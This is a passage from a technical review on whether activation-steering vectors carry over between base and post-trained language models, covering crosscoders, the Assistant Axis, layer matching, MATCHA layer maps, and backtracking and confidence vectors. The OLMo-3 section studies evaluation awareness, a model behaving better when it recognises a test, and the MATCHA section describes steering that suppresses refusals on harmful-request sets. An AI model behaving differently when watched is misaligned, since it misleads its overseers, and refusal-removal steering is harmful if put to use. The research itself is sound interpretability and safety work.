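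The chat template may affect how many crosscoder features look chat-only. In an older crosscoder trained without Gemma's template, 1.6% of features looked chat-only, compared with 4.3% in the one Minder and colleagues trained with the original method on the same two models and layer. They suggest the missing template as one reason for the difference, but the older dictionary was also much smaller, and many of the features that looked chat-only in both are artefacts.

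Repeating the replacement test in a format that both models can read would help. Minder and colleagues used a similar format to train crosscoders on Llama models. Some template embeddings differed greatly between the base and chat versions, so they replaced the header and end-of-turn markers with ordinary tokens (a pair of line breaks and a row of four hash signs). In Llama-3.1-8B they still found 97 chat-only features, 13 of which failed the check. Chat-specific features therefore don't depend entirely on unreadable markers.

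A crosscoder also can't show whether a chat-only feature is new or an old one that now fires on different text, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge. A transfer test that adds the feature's chat direction to the base model on a plain prompt would show whether the base model's later layers already respond to it.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of transfer with the assistant character. They took a direction from chat models and added it to base models, without using the chat template in either step.

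To build the Assistant Axis, Lu and colleagues had chat models play 275 roles, such as a pirate, an editor and a ghost. Each role had five system prompts and 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A language model judged whether each answer played the role, and they averaged the middle-layer activations over all tokens of the answers that passed. They also averaged the activations for answers in the model's normal voice. The axis is the average for normal answers minus the average for full role-play.

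In chat models, steering activations away from the assistant end of the axis made the model more likely to claim a human life story or an invented name, and strong steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering toward the assistant end reduced harmful answers to prompts that assign the model a villainous role.

Lu and colleagues took the axis from the instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base models. They gave the base models five plain-text openings, three about purpose ("My job is to", "My purpose is to" and "I exist to") and two about character ("I would describe myself as" and "People would say I am"). They sampled 400 completions of each opening at each steering strength and used a language model to sort them into categories.

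Steering toward the assistant end made both models describe supportive and professional work, such as therapy and consulting, more often. They described religious and spiritual purposes much less often. Both mentioned agreeable traits more, such as being kind or helpful. The other changes in character differed by model, with Gemma describing itself as less outgoing and less anxious, and Llama as less creative and less curious.

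The drop in spiritual purposes is probably the most convincing result. A vector that just made text more pleasant could explain the kindness, and perhaps the therapists, but it would be less likely to remove religion. The drop also matches the axis in chat models, where similar content lies at the other end. A change of format can't explain the shifts either, because the steered and unsteered completions begin with the same words. This direction seems to have some of the same meaning in the base models, before any chat tuning.

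Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant character mainly inherits from helpful human characters in pretraining, and that post-training adds other associations, such as being an AI. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. People usually write openings like "My job is to", so these openings make human answers more likely. The final categories for purpose had no label for an AI system, so such answers would probably have been classed as "other". The researchers chose the labels after reading short summaries of the completions, which suggests that AI answers were rare, but openings that an AI could also plausibly say would test this properly.

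Like any test that only adds a vector, this one can't show whether base models use the direction on their own. It also doesn't measure how much of the direction survived post-training. That would require running the same openings in the chat models and using an axis computed from the base models' own activations. A random-vector control would also help.

In a separate comparison, Lu and colleagues ran the instruct model's role-play answers through the Gemma 2 27B base model and built role vectors from the base model's own activations. Because both models read the same text, differences in the text can't explain any differences between their vectors. For every role, the cosine between the base and instruct vectors was above 0.99.

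That number is less impressive than it looks if it comes from the raw averages, as the definition of a role vector suggests. Averages over text share a large component that has nothing to do with the role. Suppose this component has length 20 in both models and the role-specific part has length 2. Even if the role-specific parts are at right angles to each other, the cosine is

20² / (20² + 2²) = 0.990.

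Lu and colleagues also subtracted the mean over roles and compared the main directions of variation that remained. The top three had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 between the base and instruct models. These cosines are lower but much better evidence, because the subtraction removed the shared component. They may still partly reflect style, since answers in a pirate role contain many pirate words, which any competent language model will represent.

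### Separating the format from the checkpoint

Researchers usually compare a base model steered in plain text with a chat model steered in its template. A larger effect in the chat model may then come from post-training or from the template. To separate the two, researchers can run both checkpoints in both formats, with the same vector and the same relative coefficient, and subtract the unsteered score in each condition.

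The invented numbers below are increases in a trait score. All three rows agree on the two conditions that studies usually report.

| Explanation | Base, plain | Base, template | Chat, plain | Chat, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format effect | 10 | 28 | 12 | 30 |
| Checkpoint effect | 10 | 12 | 28 | 30 |
| Effect only in chat model with template | 10 | 0 | 12 | 30 |

The usual comparison gives 30 − 10 = 20 in every case. With a format effect, the template adds 18 points in both checkpoints and post-training adds 2, while with a checkpoint effect these amounts are swapped.

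In the last row, the template helps the chat model and hurts the base model. Post-training may have tied the response to the template. But a base model that can't process the template would give the same numbers, so the researcher has to check its unsteered output with the template. If that output is mostly repetition or nonsense, the 0 isn't evidence about the vector. The plain-text comparison is still valid, and it suggests that the checkpoints respond about equally.

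A single number captures whether the two factors combine in this way:

(chat template − base template) − (chat plain − base plain).

This combination is 0 in the first two rows and 28 in the last. It is noisier than a simple comparison. If each of the four effects has an independent standard error of 3 points, the standard error is about 4.2 for the difference between two of them and 6 for the combination. Score limits can also distort it if the unsteered score in one format is already close to the maximum.

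The test needs the same vector in all four conditions. If the researcher extracts a new vector for each format, a difference between formats could come from the extraction. It is better to run all four conditions with a vector extracted from plain text, then repeat them with one extracted from templated text. Testing a native vector in each condition also shows whether a weak effect is specific to the transferred vector.

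### What each remedy costs

Plain text is the simplest prompt that both checkpoints can read. The Assistant Axis study uses plain-text openings, and the OLMo-3 persona study uses third-person sentences about Alex. Without a template, however, the chat model may stop acting as an assistant. If 40% of its chat-specific features fire mainly on template tokens, a plain-text test leaves out much of what post-training added. The test can show that a mechanism survived post-training, but it may underestimate how much the chat model's normal behaviour has changed.

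A shared neutral format, such as "User:" and "Assistant:" labels, keeps the structure of a conversation and gives both models comparable positions for extraction. But neither checkpoint is then in the format it normally works with, and small changes in wording can have large effects on a base model's behaviour. Symbols that replace the template tokens also have meanings of their own. For example, a row of hash signs marks a heading in many web documents, so a base model may predict a new section where the researcher intended a new speaker. Running two neutral formats would show how much the result depends on such details.

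Masking the template positions means leaving them out when averaging activations and not adding the vector there. This is easy to do and keeps untrained markers out of the steering vector's average, but the markers can still affect the computation because every later token can attend to them. Blocking that attention too would change the chat model much more, since it relies on these tokens. Masking also removes the position where Zhao and colleagues found refusal most clearly, so it works better for traits that show up throughout the answer than for decisions the model makes just before answering.

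A few examples in the prompt can teach a base model the format without any training. After several short exchanges, even a meaningless marker fairly reliably signals that another speaker is about to start. But the examples can also teach the behaviour under test. In the caving experiments, even generic dialogue turns greatly changed the base model's behaviour without any steering. The examples should avoid the behaviour under test, and prompts for the chat model and all unsteered runs should include the same examples. Even then, the extra turns may bring the base model closer to the chat model, in which case the test would no longer show how the base model responds by default.

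The choice of prompt format depends on the claim. Testing the base model with a plain prompt and the usual controls is enough to show that a direction already had some effect before post-training. Showing that post-training strengthened, weakened or replaced the direction requires testing both checkpoints in at least one format that works for both, and also testing the chat model in its own template.

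## Evaluation awareness across OLMo-3 training stages, and which layer matches which

After matching the steering strength and finding a prompt that works for both checkpoints, a researcher still has to choose a layer. Direct transfer keeps the same layer, which assumes that post-training left each function at its original depth. Heidari and colleagues' work is useful for examining this assumption because they searched for effective layers separately at four stages of OLMo-3's training. They studied evaluation awareness, a model's representation that someone is testing it. Safety researchers worry about it because a model that recognizes a test may behave better during the test than in ordinary use.

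### A separate direction for each checkpoint

The study covers the base, SFT and DPO checkpoints and the final reasoning model, Think, at 7 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers ran the same 16 pairs of prompts on each checkpoint. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. At each layer, the direction is the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of prompt, measured at the last prompt token.

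They then tested whether each direction could distinguish prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark, from real chatbot conversations. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random benchmark prompt scores as more evaluation-like than a random real one (0.5 is chance). Every checkpoint exceeded 0.7 at its best layer. The base models did worse than the others, and most of the improvement came with SFT. Random directions stayed close to 0.5 at every layer, so picking the best layer can't explain the result. But the two kinds of prompt also differ in topic and style, which the directions may be partly detecting.

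At several layers of the OLMo models, AUROC fell below 0.5, so the direction tended to rank the prompts in the wrong order. Someone who tested transfer at only one of those layers might conclude that training had reversed the direction, even though a different layer of the same checkpoint would have given the opposite answer.

The directions from the SFT, DPO and Think checkpoints had cosines of at least 0.998 with each other. The base checkpoint's direction had a cosine of only 0.72 with them at 7B and 0.83 at 32B.

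Heidari and colleagues didn't move any vectors between checkpoints. At a cosine of 0.998, the post-trained checkpoints' vectors are less than four degrees apart, and only 0.4% of one vector's squared length is perpendicular to the other. Swapping them at the same layer and strength should therefore make almost no difference. The effect of adding a base vector to the 7B SFT model is much harder to predict. That vector would be 44 degrees off the native direction, but the earliest persona vectors steered later checkpoints at far lower cosines.

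The gap between base and SFT may also overstate what training changed. The researchers read the direction at the last prompt token, which may play a different role in the base model than in the chat models because of the chat template. They also computed the cosines at only one layer per model size. If SFT moved the representation up or down by a few layers, they would be comparing different stages of the same computation. Computing the cosine between every base layer's direction and every SFT layer's direction would show whether it moved, without running the models again.

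### Where and how hard steering worked best

The researchers steered each checkpoint by adding its own direction while it answered 1,000 MASK prompts. They tried positive and negative strengths up to the full reference norm. A language model judged how clearly the answers showed awareness of being tested, from 0 (none) to 3 (the model changes its answer because of the test). It scored answers steered at every fourth layer at 7B and at every second layer from 22 to 40 at 32B. The table shows how often unsteered answers scored above 0 and how the largest steering effect changed between stages.

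| Checkpoint | Unsteered above 0, 7B | Unsteered above 0, 32B | Largest steering effect, 7B | Largest steering effect, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.9% | lowest | highest |
| SFT | 3.7% | 3.4% | higher | lower |
| DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% | higher again | about the same as SFT |
| Think | 3.2% | 6.1% | highest, about 0.7 points | higher again, about 0.2 points |

In the 7B model, steering effects grow at every successive stage, as the abstract says. The 32B model does not fit the abstract's description, because its base checkpoint responded most, though still less than any 7B checkpoint did.

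The best layers changed mainly at SFT. In the base models, the most responsive layers were scattered, with no clear peak. After SFT, the response was concentrated in fewer layers, which stayed much the same through DPO and Think. The layer choice therefore seems safe to reuse across the post-trained checkpoints, but much less safe between base and SFT. However, the layer grid was too coarse at 7B to detect a shift of one or two layers, and at 32B it left out more than half of the network, including everything below layer 22.

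We know less about the best strength. In the Think models, the largest effects came at the strongest push tested toward the evaluation side. The true optimum may lie beyond the tested range, so this experiment can't show whether it moved between stages. The reference norm adds uncertainty too, because its average included the padding tokens that fill up short prompts in a batch. The same nominal strength could therefore produce a different actual push if the batches were different.

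The direction hardly changed after SFT, so a new direction can't explain why steering the 7B model worked better at the Think stage than at the SFT stage. Either the later model responds more strongly or the dose changed. A new direction also can't explain why, without steering, the share of the 32B model's answers showing awareness rose from 3.8% to 6.1% between DPO and Think. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) describes a similar effect of reinforcement learning. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think differs from its predecessor only in about three more weeks of RLVR, and it mentions being tested roughly twice as often.

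The researchers used random directions as a control for their probes but not for their steering vectors. A steering strength of 1 is twice the strength the persona study used to steer OLMo-3 base checkpoints toward evil. The vector may therefore just make the model write about evaluators, which the judge would probably score as awareness.

### Why the same layer number is a good first guess

The chat model starts fine-tuning as an exact copy of the base model, and each training step changes its weights slightly. Functions tend to stay at the same layer because moving one from layer 12 to layer 16 would require building it again at layer 16 while the version at layer 12 still worked, which usually has little benefit. The coordinates also tend to stay the same, because if layer 12 began writing the same information in a new direction, every later layer that reads it would have to change too.

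Even unrelated models, which have no such shared history, match roughly by relative depth. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that evaluation awareness appears at similar relative depths in different model families, though the exact pattern across layers varies.

But a function can still move to a different layer during training. Suppose the base model recognizes by layer 14 that it is being tested, and reinforcement learning rewards acting on that recognition early, so that the chat model has it by layer 10 and uses it in layers 11 to 13. A vector taken from layer 14 of the base model and added at layer 14 of the chat model is then too late to affect those layers. The transfer test fails even though both models represent the same thing, perhaps even in the same direction.

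Some evidence suggests that a fixed probe goes out of date during training. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave models a list pairing names with tasks, then asked for the task of one name. They trained a probe on a base model to read the answer from its activations and applied it to later checkpoints from reinforcement learning on code. The probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714. The accuracy of a probe retrained at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792, so about half of the loss came from using the old probe. The comparison doesn't show whether the information had moved to other coordinates or had become harder to read in some other way.

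Matching layers by number fails when a developer removes or duplicates layers. If a developer cuts layers 21 to 24 from a 32-layer model, old layer 12 is still layer 12, but old layer 28 becomes layer 24. Matching by relative depth doesn't solve this, because it would pair old layer 12 with new layer 10 or 11.

Duplication is worse, because one layer can have two counterparts. Suppose a developer stacks layers 1 to 24 and then layers 9 to 32 to make a 48-layer model. Old layer 12 now appears at positions 12 and 28. Matching by relative depth would put its vector at position 18, which is a copy of old layer 18. In both cases, a record of how the developer built the model is more reliable than any general rule, at least until further training changes the layers.

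### Comparing every layer with every other

When there is no such record, a similarity matrix can suggest which layers correspond. It has a row for each layer of the first model and a column for each layer of the second, and each cell contains a score for how similar those two layers are.

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, fill in each cell by comparing nearest neighbours. They run 2,048 web texts through both models and keep the activations at each text's last token. For every text, they find the ten other texts with the most similar activations at one layer of the first model, then do the same at one layer of the second. The cell holds the share of neighbours the two layers have in common, averaged over all texts. Neighbours chosen at random would overlap by about 0.5%.

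For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B had seven of their ten nearest neighbours in common. Many of those texts ended by inviting readers to follow someone on Twitter. At layer 30 of Llama, all ten neighbours were different, and most of them were also neighbours at layer 40 of Gemma.

Across 24 models, the highest values ran along the diagonal from the first layers to the last. The diagonal can bend when the models differ greatly in depth. Between an 80-layer Llama and a 32-layer Mistral, the early layers matched almost one to one, while many middle layers of the larger model corresponded to a few in the smaller one. The late layers were all fairly similar, so it was hard to tell which matched which.

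The most relevant comparison for transfer is between Gemma-2-9B and its instruct version. Wolfram and Schein found that corresponding layers of the two models were very similar at every depth on web text, but that the later layers were much less similar on prompts that test instruction following. They suggest that instruction tuning mainly changes what later layers do with instructions, or that the developers may have trained only those layers.

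The web-text matrix suggests that layer order is preserved, but most transfer tests shouldn't rely on it, because refusal, sycophancy and evaluation awareness depend on how a model handles a request, which is where the two versions diverge. Researchers should compute the matrix on the prompts they plan to steer. If a function moved to another layer, similarity should be high between layers at different depths. If similarity only drops along the diagonal, as it seems to in Gemma's later layers, the activations have changed and choosing a different layer won't restore the match.

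An unsuitable set of inputs can make the matrix useless. When Wolfram and Schein used random strings of characters, layers of different models resembled each other almost regardless of depth, because they all grouped the strings by their last few characters.

### Similar activations can have different effects

A high similarity score doesn't show that two layers serve the same function. The simplest reason is that the effect of steering depends on later layers. For example, post-training could change only layers 16 to 32. The activations at layer 15 would then be identical in both checkpoints, but a vector added there could make the base model refuse and have no effect on the chat model.

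Information also stays in the residual stream after the model has used it. If layers 11 to 14 use a signal from layer 10, a probe may still detect the signal at layer 20, and the activations there may match another model's very well. But adding the vector at layer 20 can't influence layers 11 to 14, because they have already run.

Nearest neighbours also can't show whether two models use the same coordinates. Rotating all of one model's activations in the same way leaves the distances between them unchanged, so the matrix would look perfect even if a vector copied directly between the models pointed in a meaningless direction. For checkpoints of one run, it makes sense to compare the coordinates as well, for instance through the cosine between the two vectors at each pair of layers. Finding out what a layer does still requires intervening on it.

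### How a search over layers can fake transfer

Because the right layer is uncertain, researchers often try every layer and report the best one. Research on backtracking, where a reasoning model stops and returns to an earlier step, also uses such sweeps.

Suppose a transferred vector does nothing at all in a target with 32 layers. A researcher tests it at each layer and calls an effect real if chance alone would produce one that large in 5% of cases. If the 32 tests were independent, the probability of at least one false hit would be

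1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81.

The reported effect is also inflated. If every true effect is zero and each layer's estimate has a standard error of 3 points, the largest of 32 independent estimates will average about 6 points.

The real probability of a false hit is lower than 81%, because neighbouring layers have nearly the same activations and tend to give similar results. If the 32 layers behaved like eight independent ones, it would be about 34%. Dependence also mattered in a different test, in which Wolfram and Schein checked whether similarity is higher along the diagonal of the matrix. When they treated all cells as independent, the largest p-value for any pair of models was 0.0000008. When they allowed for dependence between neighbouring cells, it rose to 0.0048, which is still significant but much weaker evidence.

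Searching over coefficients also adds chances for a false hit. Ten coefficients per layer give 320 combinations, and varying the source layer as well gives 10,240.

Sampling noise is probably not a serious problem in the evaluation-awareness study. Unsteered judge scores for the 7B Think model had a standard deviation of 0.28, so the standard error over 1,000 prompts is about 0.009. The best of 80 combinations would then exceed zero by roughly 0.02 by chance, and even if steering made the scores several times more variable, the 0.7 effect would still be too large to explain by chance. But a search can also select the layer where adding any vector disturbs the model most, and using more prompts would not fix that.

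For the layer statistics at each strength, Heidari and colleagues picked the layer with the highest sum of mean score and standard deviation, using the same prompts on which they reported the result. This rule favours layers with a few extreme answers. A layer where one answer in ten scores 3 and the rest score 0 has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.9, so it would beat a layer where half the answers score 1 and the rest score 0, which has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

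Searching across layers can mislead about transfer because success at a distant layer isn't evidence of the same thing as success at the expected layer. If a vector from layer 12 of the base model works only at layer 29 of the chat model, it may be acting almost directly on the choice of output words. In that case, its success would be weak evidence that post-training kept a mechanism at layer 12.

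### Choosing the layer fairly

The easiest remedy is to choose the layer on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another. A useless vector may look good on the first set, but its effect on the second will be around zero on average. Ravulapalli and Chadha dropped one of their earlier plots because they had chosen its best layer by test accuracy.

In their steering experiments, they chose the layer by how well a probe could read the answer, so neither the real vector nor the random one was tuned for its steering effect. On questions that a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model got wrong, they steered the model toward the answer that the probe read. At the final checkpoint, this corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a random vector of equal length corrected 21. After only 1,000 training steps, the real vector had corrected 3 of 324 errors and the random one 5. They warn that the chosen layer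 differed between checkpoints, so the increase in corrections doesn't come from training alone.

The fairest transfer test often uses the layer where the target model's own vector works best. The researcher finds that layer with the first set of prompts, then tests both vectors there on the second. Since the layer wasn't chosen to suit the transferred vector, a success is convincing, but a failure is less so because that vector might have worked a few layers away.

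That is one reason to report the whole grid of layers and coefficients, including those where the output broke down. A real effect should normally extend over several neighbouring layers and grow fairly smoothly with the coefficient, so a single good cell surrounded by zeros is suspicious. The grid also shows whether the best value lies at an edge and whether the transferred and native vectors peak in different places.

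Each random control vector should go through the same full grid search as the real vector, and its best result should be used for the comparison. Testing random vectors only at the layer where the real vector did best gives the real vector an unfair advantage, because that layer was chosen using its results. If the real vector's best result beats the best results of 19 random vectors, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 20. With only three random vectors, that probability can't be lower than 1 in 4.

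This takes a lot of compute, but a smaller grid reduces it. Eight layers, ten coefficients, 19 random vectors and 100 prompts require 152,000 short answers, or 15,200 if the researcher has already fixed the coefficient.

### Layer maps learned from data

All of these methods assume that one target layer corresponds to one source layer. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, drop this assumption and learn how much each layer of one model contributes to each layer of another. Their method, MATCHA, works as follows for a map from model A to model B:

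1. Both models read the same prompt, and the method keeps the last token's activation at every layer. It rescales each layer separately, since norms grow with depth.
2. Each layer j of model A gets a key, kⱼ, which is its activation multiplied by a learned matrix. Each layer ℓ of model B has a learned query, q_ℓ, which is the same for every prompt.
3. The dot products q_ℓ·kⱼ, divided by the square root of the vectors' dimension, go through a softmax. This turns them into positive weights that sum to 1 over the layers of model A.
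4. The weighted average of model A's activations becomes the input for layer ℓ of model B. A learned matrix and a small network, shared by all layers, convert it into model B's coordinates.
5. Training adjusts all of these parts together to reduce the squared error between the predicted and the real activations of model B.

Because the keys depend on the prompt, so do the weights. They form a matrix that can be read like a similarity matrix.

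Sudakov and colleagues trained the maps on about 1,000 prompts for each of 42 ordered pairs of instruct models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They measured how often a predicted activation was closer to the real activation for the same prompt than to the real activation for any other test prompt. Between models of equal depth this happened 83% of the time, compared with 73% for a similar map that matched layers by relative depth. The weights mostly lay near the diagonal, but each layer of model B drew on several neighbouring layers. Keeping only the layer with the largest weight made the predictions clearly worse.

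That last result is weaker evidence for many-to-many correspondence than it seems. The rest of the map was trained with a mixture of layers, so removing most of the mixture would hurt performance even if a single layer could have been enough after retraining. It is also unclear how much the weights need to depend on the prompt. Replacing them with their average over prompts gave the lowest squared error in 21 of the 42 pairs, compared with 15 for the full method, though the averaged version failed badly in some pairs.

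To steer model A with a refusal vector from model B, the method runs model A normally and maps the activations of all its layers into model B's space. It adds the vector at the layer where it works best in model B, then maps the edited and unedited activations back to model A's space and takes their difference. Model A then processes the same token again with this difference added at every layer. The subtraction removes errors that both versions share, so a steering coefficient of zero changes nothing.

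The aim was to suppress refusals. The researchers chose the layer and the coefficient on separate validation prompts, then tested the result on three sets of harmful requests. In the charts of average results, MATCHA did best on all three, but on AdvBench, a set of 387 requests, it was the best method in only 10 of the 42 pairs. Averaged over all pairs, about 43% of the answers were harmful with MATCHA and 31% with relative depth. A plain two-layer network that maps all layers at once, without an explicit layer map, reached 45%.

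The plain network predicted activations much less accurately than MATCHA but steered at least as well, so similarity between activations can be a poor guide to their causal effects. Matching layers by relative depth sometimes failed completely in one direction only. Between Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, it produced 0.3% harmful answers one way and 77% the other, while MATCHA produced over 80% both ways.

The coefficient search included positive and negative values, so a transferred vector could succeed by pushing in the opposite direction from the native one. Sending random vectors through the same maps, and choosing their coefficients the same way, would show how much of the effect depends on the refusal direction.

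The gains in probing were smaller. The researchers trained probes in model B to detect wrong answers to trivia questions and applied them to mapped activations from model A. For models of equal depth, AUROC was 0.683, compared with 0.646 when layers were matched by relative depth. When model A was deeper, the two methods were nearly tied at 0.658 and 0.654.

Sudakov and colleagues did not test checkpoints from one training run. They found the largest gains between model families and suggest that fixed layer matching may be good enough within a family, so the gain is probably smallest between a base model and its chat version. The learned weights could still help detect a function that moved between layers. But neighbouring layers have such similar activations that the weights are likely to spread somewhat around the diagonal even when nothing has moved. Fitting the map from a checkpoint to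 itself, where the correct match is exactly one to one, would show how wide that spread is.

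## Backtracking and valence vectors that act only after post-training

Two studies, one on backtracking in a reasoning model and one on valence (how positive or negative a feeling is), found very similar vectors in a base model and a model trained from it. In both studies, adding the vector changed behaviour only in the post-trained model. Both papers conclude that the representation already existed after pretraining and that post-training connected it to a new behaviour.

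That conclusion depends on a null result in the base model. The usual comparison with the native vector doesn't help interpret this result, because the native vector also has little or no effect there. The base model may not use the direction this way, or the dose, layer, prompt or measurement may have hidden its response.

### Backtracking vectors in Llama-3.1-8B

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared the Llama-3.1-8B base model with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. DeepSeek made the second model by distillation, fine-tuning the base model to imitate DeepSeek's larger reasoning model, R1. The distilled model sometimes writes "Wait" or "Hmm" and then reconsiders what it has just written.

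The researchers had the distilled model answer 300 prompts and used GPT-4o to mark the sentences in which the distilled model backtracked. They then ran both models on the same answers. The vector is the mean activation shortly before a backtracking sentence minus the mean over sentences of all kinds. At layer 10, the best place to extract it was 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, which is usually the start of the previous sentence. Those tokens come before the word "Wait", so the vector is less likely to represent only that word.

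The vectors from the base and distilled models had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, an angle of about 42 degrees. Both vectors increased backtracking by similar amounts when added to the distilled model, but neither had any effect when added to the base model. The researchers also tested vectors from all 32 layers on the distilled model, and the base and distilled vectors both worked best around layer 10.

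The base vector from layer 10 doesn't directly promote the words "wait" and "but" in the output. Vectors from later layers do, but they steer less well. Later layers of the distilled model must therefore turn the direction into backtracking. Ward and colleagues suggest that the direction represents a more abstract concept, which both models have but only the distilled model uses to start backtracking.

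They don't think the direction is the whole mechanism. It is active in much of the text, including places where no backtracking follows, and it steers well at moderate strengths but not at small ones. They guess that the model combines several such signals.

Adding random Gaussian noise to the distilled model's activations also made it write "Wait" more often, and the text stayed coherent. The real vector had a much larger effect than noise or the other controls, which included vectors for deduction and for setting up a problem. But the noise result suggests that many kinds of disturbance can trigger backtracking in this model, which complicates the comparison with the base model. If the base model has no habit of writing "Wait" when it detects something wrong, it would show no effect even if the vector did make it detect something wrong.

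### What could have hidden an effect in the base model

The vector extracted from the base model worked in the distilled model, so the extraction didn't fail. The base model must have represented something useful when processing the reasoning text. The distilled model's vector also failed in the base model, so the 42-degree angle between the two vectors can't explain the null result. The remaining explanations concern how the base model responds to steering.

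A difference in activation norms is a possible but probably unlikely explanation. Ward and colleagues varied the steering strength on an absolute scale and did not report either model's norm. Low strengths had little effect even in the distilled model, so a base model with a norm several times larger might have stayed below the useful range at every strength they tried. But fine-tuning would have had to shrink the norm a great deal to create that difference. They had already collected activations from both models on the same text, so comparing the norms would be easy.

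The choice of layer worries me less. The layer sweep covered only the distilled model, and the comparison with the base model used only layer 10, but using the same layer is a sensible first guess for two checkpoints of the same model.

The paper doesn't specify the prompt format for the base model. If the prompt used the distilled model's template, it may have contained markers that weren't in the base model's training data. If it was a plain question, the base model may have given a short answer with little to reconsider. Either would make backtracking less likely, regardless of the vector's effect.

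The most serious problem is measurement. Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by counting the words "wait" and "hmm". Compared with GPT-4o's labels on the distilled model's sentences, this method had a precision of 63% without steering and 48% at the highest steering strength they checked. When they read the flagged sentences themselves, they judged about 83% to be real backtracking. That is acceptable for the distilled model, the only one they checked. A base model might well backtrack using other words, such as "Actually" or "However", which the keyword count would miss.

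Counting words can also hide a real change in the probabilities. Suppose the vector adds 3 to the logit of "Wait" (its score before conversion to a probability) in both models. If the distilled model gives the word a probability of 1% at the start of a sentence, the vector raises it to about 17%. If the base model gives it 0.001%, the vector raises it to 0.02%, or one sentence in 5,000. The count would show a large effect in one model and none in the other, although the vector raised the logit by the same amount in both.

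A better test would give both models the distilled model's answers and measure the log-probability of "Wait" at the start of each sentence, with and without the vector. Both would then read the same text, in which backtracking is natural, which would also mostly remove the prompt problem. If the vector raised the log-probability equally in both models, fine-tuning would have made the word more common without changing the vector's effect.

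### Steering base models into reasoning

Later work seems to contradict the null result. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) steered base models with vectors for different kinds of reasoning step, and some of the steered models solved maths problems almost as well as reasoning models do.

The method sorts a reasoning model's sentences into categories, such as doing arithmetic or checking a result. For each category, it trains a vector that makes the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's text. The base model then writes the answer while the reasoning model processes the same text, and the reasoning model's activations determine which vector to add to the base model at each point.

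In the first version of the paper, from October 2025, the best result came from pairing the Qwen2.5-32B base model with the reasoning model QwQ-32B. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, steering raised the base model's accuracy from 63.4% to 84.4%, which recovered 91% of the gap to QwQ-32B's 86.4%.

Much of that gain doesn't depend on the category vectors. The method also adds a general vector, trained on samples of the reasoning model's text, and this alone brought accuracy to 76.8%. Keeping the general vector but replacing the category vectors with random ones gave 77.2%. The directions of the category vectors therefore account for about 7 of the 21 points.

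The first version gave mixed results for Llama-3.1-8B and its DeepSeek distillation, the pair used in the backtracking study. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose from 37.8% to 63.4%, compared with 83.4% for the distilled model. Accuracy on MATH500 rose only from 27.8% to 29.6%, compared with 79.8% for the distilled model.

Even the GSM8K gain may come partly from the distilled model's own ability. The method tried up to 50 combinations of steering strength and span, then kept the token to which the distilled model assigned the highest probability. With a narrower search, accuracy was only 54.6%.

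Venhoff and colleagues revised the method in July 2026 so that a small trained network sets the steering strength from the base model's activations. The revised version uses a plain question-and-answer prompt, with no chat template and no request to reason step by step. Steering recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained with reinforcement learning, but only about 11% for distilled ones. For the Llama pair, it recovered effectively none of it (between −5.5% and 1.2% on three sets of maths problems).

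So the two studies hardly conflict on the pair they share. The difference between training methods also makes sense, because reinforcement learning rewards answers the model itself produced and so mostly strengthens behaviours that already occur occasionally. Distillation trains on another model's text, so it can teach habits the base model never had. The distilled Llama may have learned backtracking from R1.

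In the revised result, training determined the vectors and their strengths in the base model itself, and the prompt was plain text, so neither a badly scaled vector nor an unreadable template can explain why this pair gained nothing. But the outcome measured was accuracy, and the categories used most often for this pair were restating the question and doing arithmetic, so the result is only weak evidence about backtracking.

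An example from another pair of models shows how the keyword count can miss backtracking. Venhoff and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-32B with vectors trained on the text of a reasoning model that had been trained from it with reinforcement learning. On one problem, the steered base model gave an answer, wrote that "this seems to be an underestimation", checked by hand and found the right solution. This is backtracking in the ordinary sense, but the passage contains neither "wait" nor "hmm", so the metric from the Llama study would have scored it as zero.

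### Confidence as a candidate for the shared concept

If the backtracking direction represents something more abstract, low confidence is a natural candidate. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied the point where a reasoning model has just proposed an answer and will either commit to it or reconsider. They tested three 32-billion-parameter models, including OLMo-3-32B-Think and a DeepSeek distillation of Qwen.

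After each proposed answer, the researchers added a sentence asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. The vector is the mean activation for high ratings minus the mean for low ones. They added or subtracted this vector at the end of proposed answers, without the rating sentence, and measured the probability that the next word would be a word like "Wait" or "But". In the OLMo model, subtracting the vector raised this probability by 0.36, and adding the vector lowered it by 0.22.

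This was about as effective as a vector built directly from the difference between committing and reconsidering. But the two vectors were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.028, and the directly built vector hardly changed the confidence ratings. Like the Llama backtracking vector, the confidence vector seems to act on something that comes before word choice. Its closest words in the OLMo vocabulary are "flawless" and "perfected" at one end and "questionable" and "controversial" at the other.

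No direct evidence yet shows that the two studies found the same thing. Cheng and colleagues did not test a base model, and they name tracking the direction through post-training as a next step. In their distilled model, activations along the confidence direction did not predict whether the model would commit to an answer. The rank correlation was 0.00, compared with 0.49 and 0.64 in their two models trained with reinforcement learning.

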